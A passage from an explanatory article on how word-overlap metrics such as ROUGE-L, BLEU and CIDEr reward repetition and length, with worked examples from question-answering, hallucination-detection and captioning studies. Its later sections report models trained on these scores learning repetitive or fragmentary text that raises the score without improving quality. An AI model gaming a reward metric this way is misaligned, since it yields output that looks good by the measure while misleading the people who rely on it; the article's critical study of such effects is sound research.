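Shorter answers could also explain the lead, but Song and colleagues don't report answer lengths. Their prompt for short-answer questions allowed up to 150 words. A 150-word answer to the rhetorical-relations question would have a ROUGE-L F1 of at most 0.10, compared with 0.42 for PaLM 2's wrong answer.

At least one GPT-3.5 answer exceeded the limit, at about 184 words, while the reference has about 95. The answer responds to a question about language generation, and Song and colleagues print it as an example of faulty reasoning. It uses the phrase "language understanding" five times. One answer from each model is little evidence, but repetition was evidently not limited to PaLM 2.

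Worked examples encourage brief answers in the expected form, so comparing prompts with and without them gives a rough test of whether answer form or repetition explains PaLM 2's lead. Leaving out tree-of-thought prompting, for which many results are missing, four prompts had worked examples and four did not, giving 24 scores for each group. PaLM 2 beat both GPT models on 23 of the 24 scores without examples, but on only 15 of the 24 with them. A difference in form would easily explain this smaller lead. Repetition would explain it only if the examples also stopped PaLM 2 from repeating itself or led the GPT models to start.

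PaLM 2's scores also changed in different directions. On questions with shared context, adding worked examples to the basic prompt raised its CIDEr score from 23.19 to 57.25 and its ROUGE-L score from 10.89 to 13.28, but lowered its BLEU score from 3.35 to 1.16. A change in repetition is unlikely to explain all three results. A few short answers that match their references exactly could raise an averaged CIDEr score this much, but would barely affect BLEU if the scoring program pooled matches over all the answers.

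A direct test would score every answer three times: as written, with the repeats removed, and with the repeats replaced by unrelated words. Comparing the first two scores would show the total effect of the repeats, and the third would separate the effect of repetition from that of length. The test wouldn't need new answers, because the program that Song and colleagues released saves each model's answers in a file. Their instructions cover answering the questions and calculating accuracy, but give no command for overlap scores. The abstract for their 2023 presentation of NLPBench at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference mentions neither overlap scores nor repetition.

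### Copying the question five times

The clearest case of repetition earning a good score comes from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has an average of about 12 paragraph-length answers. A program compares a model's answer with each human answer and keeps the best score.

Krishna and colleagues built a question-answering system that ranked first on the public leaderboard for this dataset, then examined how meaningful its ROUGE-L score was. They scored two outputs that don't answer the question. One was the question itself copied five times, and the other was a human answer to an unrelated question, picked at random from the training data. They compared both with RAG and BART + DPR, two earlier systems that look up Wikipedia passages before writing an answer.

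| Output | ROUGE-L, 1,507 validation questions | ROUGE-L, 600 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |

The copied question adds no information, yet it scored higher than both earlier systems on the validation questions. On the test questions, it scored higher than RAG but half a point lower than BART + DPR.

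Repeating a question can raise its ROUGE-L score when the reference is long. Suppose a 20-word question shares five words, in order, with a 150-word reference. Its F1 is 10/170, or 0.06. If each further copy adds four words to the longest common subsequence, five copies match 21 words and score 42/250, or 0.17. With a 10-word reference, the subsequence would soon stop growing, and each new copy after that would lower the score.

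The experiment doesn't isolate repetition, though, because it has no score for copying the question once. Part of the 20.0 must come from using the question's words, which tend to recur in answers to it.

### Repeating an answer's opening

Krishna and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repetition in a second experiment. They cut each of their system's answers to its opening and scored it, then repeated the opening until it was as long as the original answer and scored it again. The full answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4.

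| Share of the answer kept | Tokens kept | ROUGE-L of the opening | ROUGE-L after repeating it to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37.0 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 55.7 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 80% | 149.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

The full answer scores 7.0 points more than its first tenth. Repeating that tenth ten times recovers 0.8 of those points, or about 11%. Repeating the first fifth recovers 0.3 of the 3.6 points between it and the full answer, or about 8%. So most of the gain from length comes from new text, and continuing an answer would raise its score much more than repeating its opening.

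The experiment's new text can include repetition, because a point restated with some fresh words around it counts as new. For example, one of the system's answers, on why boats are white, ends two successive sentences with "those are the ones I know of" and then gives further reasons. The exact copies in the last column may therefore understate what a naturally repetitive model gains.

Ten copies of an 18-token opening would be useless to a reader, but in this column they score slightly higher than one copy.

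### A possible quirk in the software

The scoring program may be part of the reason repetition lowered scores so little. Krishna and colleagues also reported a single-word F1 score, which ignores word order. For some outputs, ROUGE-L was higher than this F1. That could not happen if the two scores counted the same tokens, because every word in the longest common subsequence is also a shared word.

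| Output (test questions) | F1 on single words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 17.1 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| T5-base, a model that looks nothing up | 16.1 | 19.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system, cautious word choice | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system, freer word choice | 25.4 | 21.5 |

The programs behind the two columns must have processed the text differently. The F1 program may have dropped common words such as "the", or the ROUGE-L program may have counted each distinct word only once when it measured the length of a candidate. In the second case, repeats would not reduce precision, which would help the copied question's score and explain why repeating an opening never lowered its score. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. But the copied question may have scored well partly because of how this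 ROUGE-L program counts words, and a different one might score it lower.

The last two rows show the same system with two settings. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The cautious setting chooses only from the most likely words, whose probabilities add up to 0.6, and the freer setting raises this limit to 0.9. Volunteers compared answers from both settings and judged which was more coherent and less repetitive. They chose the freer setting in 50% of 158 ratings and the cautious one in 27%. The cautious setting scores higher on ROUGE-L but lower on single-word F1.

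ROUGE-L was partly right, because the volunteers also found that the cautious setting answered the question better, by 41% to 30%. But anyone choosing between the settings by ROUGE-L would have picked the answers that people found less coherent, and could not have seen this trade-off from the score.

### Human answers with lower scores

The system's answers also outscored human ones. Krishna and colleagues scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers. These answers averaged 21.2, compared with 24.4 for their system. They then showed volunteers the human and system answers side by side, in random order.

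| Question to the volunteers | Chose the system's answer | Chose the human answer | Tie | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers the question better? | 14% | 68% | 18% | 203 |
| Which is more coherent? | 7% | 71% | 21% | 108 |
| Which is more factually correct? | 2% | 76% | 22% | 86 |

The 20 volunteers were mostly graduate students in computer science and often knew little about the topics, so their judgments of fact are weaker evidence than the lopsided percentages make them seem. They also found answers hard to judge when one part was correct and the rest contained contradictions or repetitions. But they preferred the human answers by a large margin on every question, while ROUGE-L scored the human answers lower than the model's.

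The dataset exaggerates this reversal somewhat. People who answer on Reddit can read earlier answers and may choose to say something different, which reduces the overlap between human answers. The longest answer is also not necessarily the most similar to the others. When Krishna and colleagues instead used the most similar pair of human answers to each question, the average score was 26.2, higher than their system's.

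One question, about protecting electronics from solar flares, shows how little the scores had to do with content. A human answer about metal containers and sealed bags scored 18.6, while an answer to a different question, about fast and slow lanes, scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to a generated answer that keeps returning to the cost of protection. Even the shortened version printed by Krishna and colleagues uses "expensive" five times and the phrase "shield your electronics from solar flares" three times. Nobody rescored the answer without the repeats, but judging by the experiment with repeated openings, its length and varied filler probably helped it more than the repetition did.

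### A pass mark for short answers

References are much shorter in most question-answering research, where the expected answer is often a name or a number. Repetition then lowers ROUGE-L, which distorts results in a different way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this distortion in research on *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false answers. Many researchers try to build detectors that spot hallucinations without knowing the correct answer. To test a detector, they need to know which answers are false. Checking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so they often count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3 and as a hallucination otherwise.

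This rule fails on many correct answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference is just "1813". The model's sentence has 12 words, one of which matches, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and it counts as a hallucination. In general, even if an answer of *n* words contains the whole reference of *m* words, it passes only when

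$$\frac{2m}{m+n} \ge t \iff n \le \left(\frac{2}{t}-1\right)m$$

where *t* is the pass mark. With *t* = 0.3, a correct answer can be at most 5.67 times as long as the reference. For a one-word reference, this means five words. The answer "1813" passes when the model writes it five times and fails when the model writes it six times.

The opposite error occurs when a wrong answer passes because it shares words with the reference. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of a television series, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.50 and the answer passes. If the model wrote its wrong answer twice, F1 would fall to 0.33 and the answer would still pass. A third copy would lower F1 to 0.25, and the rule would reject the answer because of the repetition rather than the wrong number.

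Changing the pass mark reduces one error but increases the other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) uses F1 pass marks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which would allow a correct answer to a one-word reference to have up to 19, five or three words. It also uses recall with a pass mark of 1, so an answer must contain the entire reference but can be any length. This rule would grade both examples correctly, but it would also pass "23 or 24 episodes" and, for the date of the novel, a list of every year from 1800 to 1820.

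### Comparing the pass mark with people

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the 0.3 pass mark on answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions that people had typed into Google. The alternative was an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference. Three people then graded 200 of the answers. The published rates for this sample fit only one set of counts:

| | Of 70 answers that people called wrong | Of 130 answers that people called right |
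|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L marked as wrong | 67 | 100 |
| LLM judge marked as wrong | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE-L caught nearly all the wrong answers, but it also rejected 100 of the 130 right ones. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision and faults it for missing hallucinations. The counts show the reverse.)

To study how ROUGE-L fails, the researchers deliberately chose cases where it and the judge disagreed, so these are not error rates for ordinary answers. The two graders must have agreed on at least 58 of the 200 answers, because they marked 167 and 91 as wrong, which adds up to 258. But the sample certainly contains far more disagreements than a random one would, which makes at least one of the graders look worse than usual.

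The table shows the share of answers that each method counted as correct across all 3,610 questions, for Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model.

| Model | Worked examples | ROUGE-L pass mark | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral | Yes | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama | No | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama | Yes | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Without worked examples, ROUGE-L passed only a fifth as many of Mistral's answers as the judge did. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often ignored this. Five examples of short answers nearly tripled Mistral's accuracy by ROUGE-L, while the judge found it slightly less accurate than before. GPT-3.5 had shown the same pattern in NLPBench, with higher overlap scores and lower accuracy after it saw examples. (Llama's large drop with the judge has another cause. It refused to answer 692 questions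 when it had examples and 139 when it didn't, and refusals count as wrong.)

Much of the trouble comes from the fixed pass mark. Between an answer that the judge accepted and one that it rejected, ROUGE-L gives the accepted answer the higher score 83% of the time for Mistral and 88% of the time for Llama, averaged over three datasets. BLEU does so 68% and 62% of the time. ROUGE-L scores therefore contain a fair amount of information about whether short factual answers are correct, and a single pass mark discards much of it.

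### How repetition makes a detector look better

In the same study, the researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding anything new. The results are *AUROC* values, which measure how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones. They are easy to misread as ROUGE scores because the caption says that simple repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores.

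AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every answer a number, which is higher for answers it treats as more suspicious. AUROC is the share of all pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, in which the wrong answer has the higher number, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs where the wrong answer is higher}) + \tfrac12(\text{tied pairs})}{(\text{wrong answers}) \times (\text{right answers})}$$

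A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Times repeated | Google questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

The detector seems to get better every time the answers get more repetitive. (SQuAD and TriviaQA are two other question datasets.)

The labels are the likely explanation. Repetition lowers the ROUGE-L scores of answers to short references, so more of the correct answers fall below 0.3 and get the label "hallucination". Longer answers fall below this threshold with fewer copies. An answer identical to its reference still passes with five copies, at 0.33. A correct answer twice as long as its reference passes with two copies, at 0.40, but fails with three, at 0.29. With five copies, an answer passes only if the original was no more than 13%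 longer than the reference. The label "correct" then indicates little more than that the original answer was short, so a detector that responds to length will agree with the labels very well.

In a small example, six questions have one-word references, and a "detector" only counts the words in the original answer. The three right answers each contain the reference once, and the three wrong ones don't contain it.

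| Answer | Words | Really right? | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L F1 when written twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C | 10 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| D | 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | No | 0 | 0 |
| F | 12 | No | 0 | 0 |

When answers are labeled by whether they are true, the detector scores the wrong answer higher than the right one in six of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. With a ROUGE-L pass mark of 0.3, C is labeled a hallucination, and the detector ranks seven of eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88. If the model writes every answer twice, the ROUGE-L score of every right answer falls, and B fails too. A is then the only answer labeled correct, and because it is also the shortest, the AUROC rises to 1 even though the detector is useless.

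*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) covers the general case of a grading method that systematically mislabels certain kinds of answers. The distortion of AUROC grows with the share of mislabeled answers and with the difference between how well the detector ranks them and how well it ranks the rest. In the example, B and C are mislabeled because they are long, and length is the property that the detector measures. The study also shows that a researcher could pick the grading method that ranks a favored detector near the top.

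The researchers don't say which detector they used for the repetition table. Two of the three starting values, 0.852 and 0.843, match those reported elsewhere in the paper for *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the model found its own words. But perplexity scored 0.516 on SQuAD, where the repetition table starts at 0.842. If the researchers ran the detector again on the repeated text, some of the change in AUROC may have come from changes in the detector's scores, since repeated text is easy for language models to predict. The table also lacks ROUGE-L scores for the repeated answers and an AUROC based on the LLM judge, either of which would help show how much of the change came from the detector.

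### Length as a detector

Other results in *The Illusion of Progress* support the explanation without relying on artificial repetition. The paper tests the number of words in an answer as a detector and compares it with published methods. These are the AUROC values for Mistral's answers to the Google questions, without worked examples.

| Detector | With ROUGE-L labels | With LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|
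| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Eigenscore and semantic entropy both compare several answers the model gives to the same question. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states vary between the answers, and semantic entropy measures how much the meanings vary. Semantic entropy comes first with the judge's labels but last with ROUGE-L labels, where length alone beats all three methods.

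Eigenscore depends heavily on answer length. For Mistral, its correlation with length was 0.894, against 0.631 for semantic entropy, so much of its success with ROUGE-L labels probably came from measuring length indirectly. Length does carry some information about correctness, since the models' false answers tended to be longer than their true ones, and it reaches 0.634 even with the judge's labels.

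The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9% in detector performance, comes from the perplexity row, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the higher number, as is usual for a drop, gives 31%. However, random guessing scores an AUROC of 0.5, so perplexity's advantage over guessing shrinks by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

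Later researchers have begun to check for length directly. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) studies models that answer from documents they have looked up. Before testing any detector, it matches false and true answers by length, so that both groups come from the same length ranges. Length alone then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which is close to guessing, so a detector can't succeed by counting words. However, the matching doesn't control for repetition, because it uses the total number of words and counts a repeated word like any other.

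Matching answers by length only works if their lengths vary, and in some datasets they barely do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares detectors with a plain token count on the same answers, then repeats the comparison within five groups of similar length. Grouping by length was possible for one dataset, RAGTruth. On LongWiki, 99.45% of the valid answers from one Llama 2 model reached the 256-token limit, so almost all were the same length and the results couldn't show how the detectors would do on shorter answers.

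## What happens when models are trained to raise overlap scores

In the experiments so far, researchers scored models after training, so a flaw in a metric could distort a comparison but couldn't change how a model writes. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used these scores to train captioning and summarization models, and a flaw in the metric can then affect what the model learns to write.

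### Turning a score into a training signal

A language model ordinarily learns by predicting each next word of a human-written text, which is called supervised training. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. The reward was CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr with clipping and a length penalty.

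For each photograph, the model writes two captions. It builds one by always choosing the most probable next word, and the other by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. CIDEr-D scores both against the human captions, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

where *w<sup>s</sup>* is the random caption, *ŵ* is the most-probable-word caption, *r* is the score and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to a caption. If the random caption scores higher, the model becomes more likely to write it. If it scores lower, the model becomes less likely to. The score applies to the caption as a whole, so a useless repeated word in a winning caption gets the same push as the words that earned the score.

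On COCO captions, this training raised CIDEr-D from 90.9 to 106.3 (with scores multiplied by 100), BLEU-4 from 28.6 to 31.9 and ROUGE-L from 52.3 to 54.3. The gains in BLEU and ROUGE-L are only weak evidence of better captions, since both reward much the same overlap as CIDEr-D.

### Why a small flaw grows

The answer "the bridge collapsed because" scores 0.14 on BLEU-4 against its 12-word reference when written once and 0.21 when written twice. If a model has a 1% chance of writing it twice, the repetition adds less than 0.001 to the model's average score. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest BLEU score, that will be the doubled version whenever it appears, which is 63% of the time.

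*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tried this kind of selection on real summaries, keeping the best of up to 2,048 attempts. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by reward models trained on people's preferences. ROUGE also agreed with people's choices less often as the summaries improved, falling from about 57% of the time for summaries from supervised models to about 50%, which is chance level, for summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

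Some training methods magnify small differences further. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular recent method, generates several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, give the formula for the *advantage* of answer *i*, which determines how strongly the training favors it:

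$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores higher, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether it leads by 0.1 or 0.001. A tiny bonus for repetition can therefore have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equal. To limit such effects, researchers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

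### Long captions and repeated words

Dos Santos and colleagues found that models trained to raise CIDEr-D scores repeat words. The repetition is easy to see on #PraCegoVer, a collection of Instagram pictures with Portuguese descriptions for blind people. Each picture has one description, and the descriptions average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8.

If the reference has 38 words and the model can write only 20 sensible ones, CIDEr-D's length penalty cuts the caption's score by about 99%. Adding 18 copies of a word already in the caption removes the penalty, so the score rises about twentyfold despite the clipping.

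CIDEr-R, the replacement that dos Santos and colleagues propose, has two milder penalties. For a candidate *c* and a reference *s* with lengths *l(c)* and *l(s)*, they are

$$Pen_L = e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s))^2}{l(s)^2}}, \qquad Pen_R = \prod_{w} f(w)^{1/l(c)}$$

The product has one factor, *f(w)*, for each distinct word *w* in the candidate. For a word that also occurs in the reference, *f(w)* is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the difference between its counts in the two texts. For any other word, *f(w)* is 1 divided by its count in the candidate. CIDEr-R multiplies the clipped similarity by *Pen<sub>R</sub>*<sup>0.8</sup> · *Pen<sub>L</sub>*<sup>0.2</sup>.

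The table shows both metrics for the 38-word example, calculated from single words only and assuming that all words have equal weight and none occurs twice in the reference. A value of 1 would mean that the caption keeps all the similarity its 20 words have with the reference.

| Caption | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-R |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different words | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 18 more copies of one word | 0.23 | 0.22 |
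| One more copy each of 18 words | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Under CIDEr-R, both kinds of padding lower the score. Most of the change comes from the gentler length penalty, which leaves little reason to pad. The repetition penalty lowers the score of the caption with 19 copies of one word by only 6%, because the exponent 1/*l(c)* spreads the penalty over the whole caption.

For example, given an aerial photograph of a bridge toll plaza, the model trained on CIDEr-D wrote "aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial aerial aerial") and used "casas" ("houses") six times. The model trained on CIDEr-R described an aerial photo of Brasília with a blue sky. It didn't repeat itself, but it left out the bridge and the cars.

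Dos Santos and colleagues also trained models on English COCO captions, using only the longest of the five references for each picture. These longest references averaged 13.7 words. For a picture of a cat looking at its reflection, the CIDEr-D model wrote "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". The CIDEr-R model wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". The CIDEr-D caption has 13 words, although the reference for this picture has only eight, so the model had probably learned to match the usual length of its training captions.

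The measured results are less clear than the examples:

| Dataset | Reward | CIDEr-D | CIDEr-R | ROUGE-L | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all references | CIDEr-D | 120.5 | 121.6 | 57.5 | 21.1 |
| COCO, all references | CIDEr-R | 116.2 | 124.2 | 57.2 | 20.3 |
| COCO, longest reference only | CIDEr-D | 97.9 | 101.0 | 36.8 | 22.7 |
| COCO, longest reference only | CIDEr-R | 93.5 | 110.5 | 36.2 | 23.5 |
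| #PraCegoVer, about 63,000 pictures | CIDEr-D | 4.7 | 10.8 | 14.5 | – |
| #PraCegoVer, about 63,000 pictures | CIDEr-R | 3.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 | – |

Scores on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in captions, are slightly higher for CIDEr-R training with one long reference and for CIDEr-D training with all five references. On #PraCegoVer, where the repetition was worst, the repetitive model trained on CIDEr-D scores higher on every metric except CIDEr-R, which the other model was trained on. Dos Santos and colleagues did not count repeated words or ask people to rate the trained models' captions, so the evidence for CIDEr-R consists largely of examples.

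CIDEr-R can still favor badly repetitive text. In one test, dos Santos and colleagues compared a garbled caption containing "on the on on on cat" with five correct ones. CIDEr-D scored the garbled caption above all five, and CIDEr-R scored it above three.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE-L

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the self-critical method to train a model to summarize news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. They trained another model on a mixture of ROUGE-L and ordinary next-word prediction. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote each one.

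| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable and least relevant summaries. Their most common fault was a string of fragments at the end. One summary about a racing driver ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary scores 41.58.

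Such fragments can raise ROUGE-L when enough of their words extend the longest common subsequence. At the model's average score of 0.39, one word in five is enough, and words like "in" and "and" often extend it.

This experiment can't show whether ROUGE-L also encourages repetition, because the program blocked repeated three-word sequences. Paulus and colleagues had noticed that human summaries almost never contain them, so they gave zero probability to any word that would complete a repeat. Their model gained ROUGE points with bad text, but the problem was not repetition.

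The mixture worked better because next-word prediction penalizes text that people would be unlikely to write. Compared with training on ROUGE-L alone, it scored about two points lower on ROUGE-L and nearly three points higher on readability. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly found that training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE scores but lowered scores on metrics based on question answering.

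### Audio captions in 2025

Researchers still train models this way. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) describes CIDEr as the reward in self-critical training. *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, a paper on captioning sound recordings that Ahn, Byun and colleagues presented at Interspeech in August 2025, names word repetition as a frequent side effect of optimizing metrics directly. One model trained on CIDEr described an organ with "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background".

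Ahn and colleagues think the model repeats the phrase because repetition raises its CIDEr score. That may explain the repetition in general, but it probably doesn't explain this caption. Only one of the five references contains "musical instrument", and only once, so the second copy would earn no credit under CIDEr-D. If all n-grams were weighted equally, the caption would score higher without the second copy. PaLM 2's "Elaboration" is another case where a model with high overlap scores repeated itself and the repetition didn't help.

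Their remedy replaces CIDEr with a two-part reward. One part is the score from CLAP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a sound, minus 0.1 for every repeated word. The other is a rating from a language model. Thirty people rated captions for 20 recordings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Training | CIDEr | Naturalness | Relevance to the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | Supervised | 0.40 | 2.73 | 3.69 |
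| Clotho | CIDEr reward | 0.44 | 3.89 | 3.52 |
| Clotho | New reward | 0.27 | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| AudioCaps | Supervised | 0.60 | 4.37 | 3.64 |
| AudioCaps | CIDEr reward | 0.73 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| AudioCaps | New reward | 0.41 | 4.53 | 3.82 |

Training on CIDEr made captions sound more natural on one dataset and much less natural on the other. The drops in relevance are small, given that the test used only 20 recordings. The clearest result is that the captions people liked best had by far the lowest CIDEr scores.

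The penalty matters more than the switch away from word overlap. On AudioCaps, using CLAP alone as the reward led to a fluency-error score of 0.83, and adding the repetition penalty cut it to 0.08. Ahn and colleagues didn't try CIDEr with the same penalty, so their results don't show whether the penalty would have been enough to fix CIDEr. The penalty is also crude, since a third of the 0.3 it deducts from the organ caption is for the second "a".

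Other recent papers report the same problem with different rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques similar to human ones. It wrote far too many critiques when the reward measured recall, and eventually repeated identical ones when the reward used F1. The reward in *ReasonXL* (2026) penalizes repeated phrases, overused words and repeated characters. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training with a rubric-based reward raised a model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, so rewards that don't count shared words can also encourage repetition.

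### BLEU as a reward for chat models

*BLEUBERI* is the best evidence in BLEU's favor. With five references, the chatbot answer with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred in 74.2% of pairs, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's figure fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

The researchers then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward, on 5,000 prompts where the models' first attempts had scored badly. The references came from an existing dataset, and humans wrote nearly half of the pool they were drawn from. The table gives average scores, assigned by a language model, on four benchmarks of general instructions.

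| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | BLEU reward | Supervised, equal number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 |

BLEU training clearly improved all three models and came close to training with a reward model. Random rewards hardly changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains depended on BLEU. But supervised training on the same references did as well or better with both Qwen models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good references, regardless of the training method.

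Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

The researchers also measured repetition, as the share of repeated phrases of one to four words. The BLEU-trained models repeated themselves more than those trained with a reward model in all three cases:

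| Starting model | BLEU reward | Reward model | Supervised, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5% | 13.2% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.5% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 17.4% |

Length probably explains the difference in repetition for Qwen. The BLEU-trained Qwen models wrote longer answers, and longer texts naturally repeat more phrases. On the one benchmark where their answers were slightly shorter, the repetition rates were almost equal. The BLEU-trained Llama model repeated more even though it wrote less, so length can't explain the difference there. There are no figures for the models before training, so it isn't clear whether training with BLEU increased repetition or training with the reward model reduced it.

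On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained Qwen 7B scored higher for factual accuracy than the version trained with a reward model (89.0 vs. 87.0 and 54.2 vs. 50.5). The two scored about the same on the third (60.5 vs. 60.7). The scoring tool splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web searches, but it doesn't check whether the answer addresses the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named a woman who had died, gave the wrong birthday and never stated an age. It still earned credit for true statements, such as the claim that she had lived through the Second World War.

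### Why BLEU did better here

*BLEUBERI* credits stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that a modern model and algorithm aren't enough. They also used GRPO with small Qwen2.5 models, but their reward was ROUGE-L and their references included casual answers from Reddit.

| | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | After ROUGE-L training |
|---|---|---|
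| Repeated bigrams | 4.69% | 8.59% |
| Average length in words | 194 | 182 |
| GPT-4's rating (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.37 |
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.31 |

Repetition nearly doubled even though the answers became shorter. GPT-4 rated the model lower after training, while four of the researchers rated it about the same. The references may have caused some of the repetition, because supervised training on them also produced a high repetition rate, 8.29%. But training with BERTScore, a metric that compares word meanings, used the same references and left the rate at 4.55%, so the choice of metric mattered too.

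The studies also started with different kinds of models. Li and colleagues used models that already followed instructions well, so training on an overlap metric had less to improve. The Qwen models in *BLEUBERI* had not been trained to follow instructions and often ignored the prompt. For such a model, matching a good reference's format and vocabulary is an improvement.

Reference length also matters. *BLEUBERI* trained Qwen 7B on references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model's benchmark average barely rose, from 34.3 to 34.6. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training. For many prompts, it could not write enough to avoid the brevity penalty, so BLEU would have rewarded almost any extra text up to the limit. A similar run with the original references, which had at most 512 tokens, reached 45.3.

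A capable model can usually fill the expected length with relevant sentences, while the captioning model trained on #PraCegoVer apparently could not, which probably explains much of the difference in repetition. This is less reassuring for exam questions, where the model may not know the answer. *BLEUBERI* left out answers of fewer than ten words when it compared BLEU with people's choices, and BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics and reasoning.

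## Whether newer evaluation methods resist repetition

Training on BERTScore avoided the rise in repetition that Li and colleagues found with ROUGE-L, so changing the metric can help. But a newer metric isn't always more resistant to repetition. BERTScore lacks BLEU's clipping, and another metric, BARTScore, can score a summary higher after someone adds thirty copies of its last four words.

### Metrics built on language models

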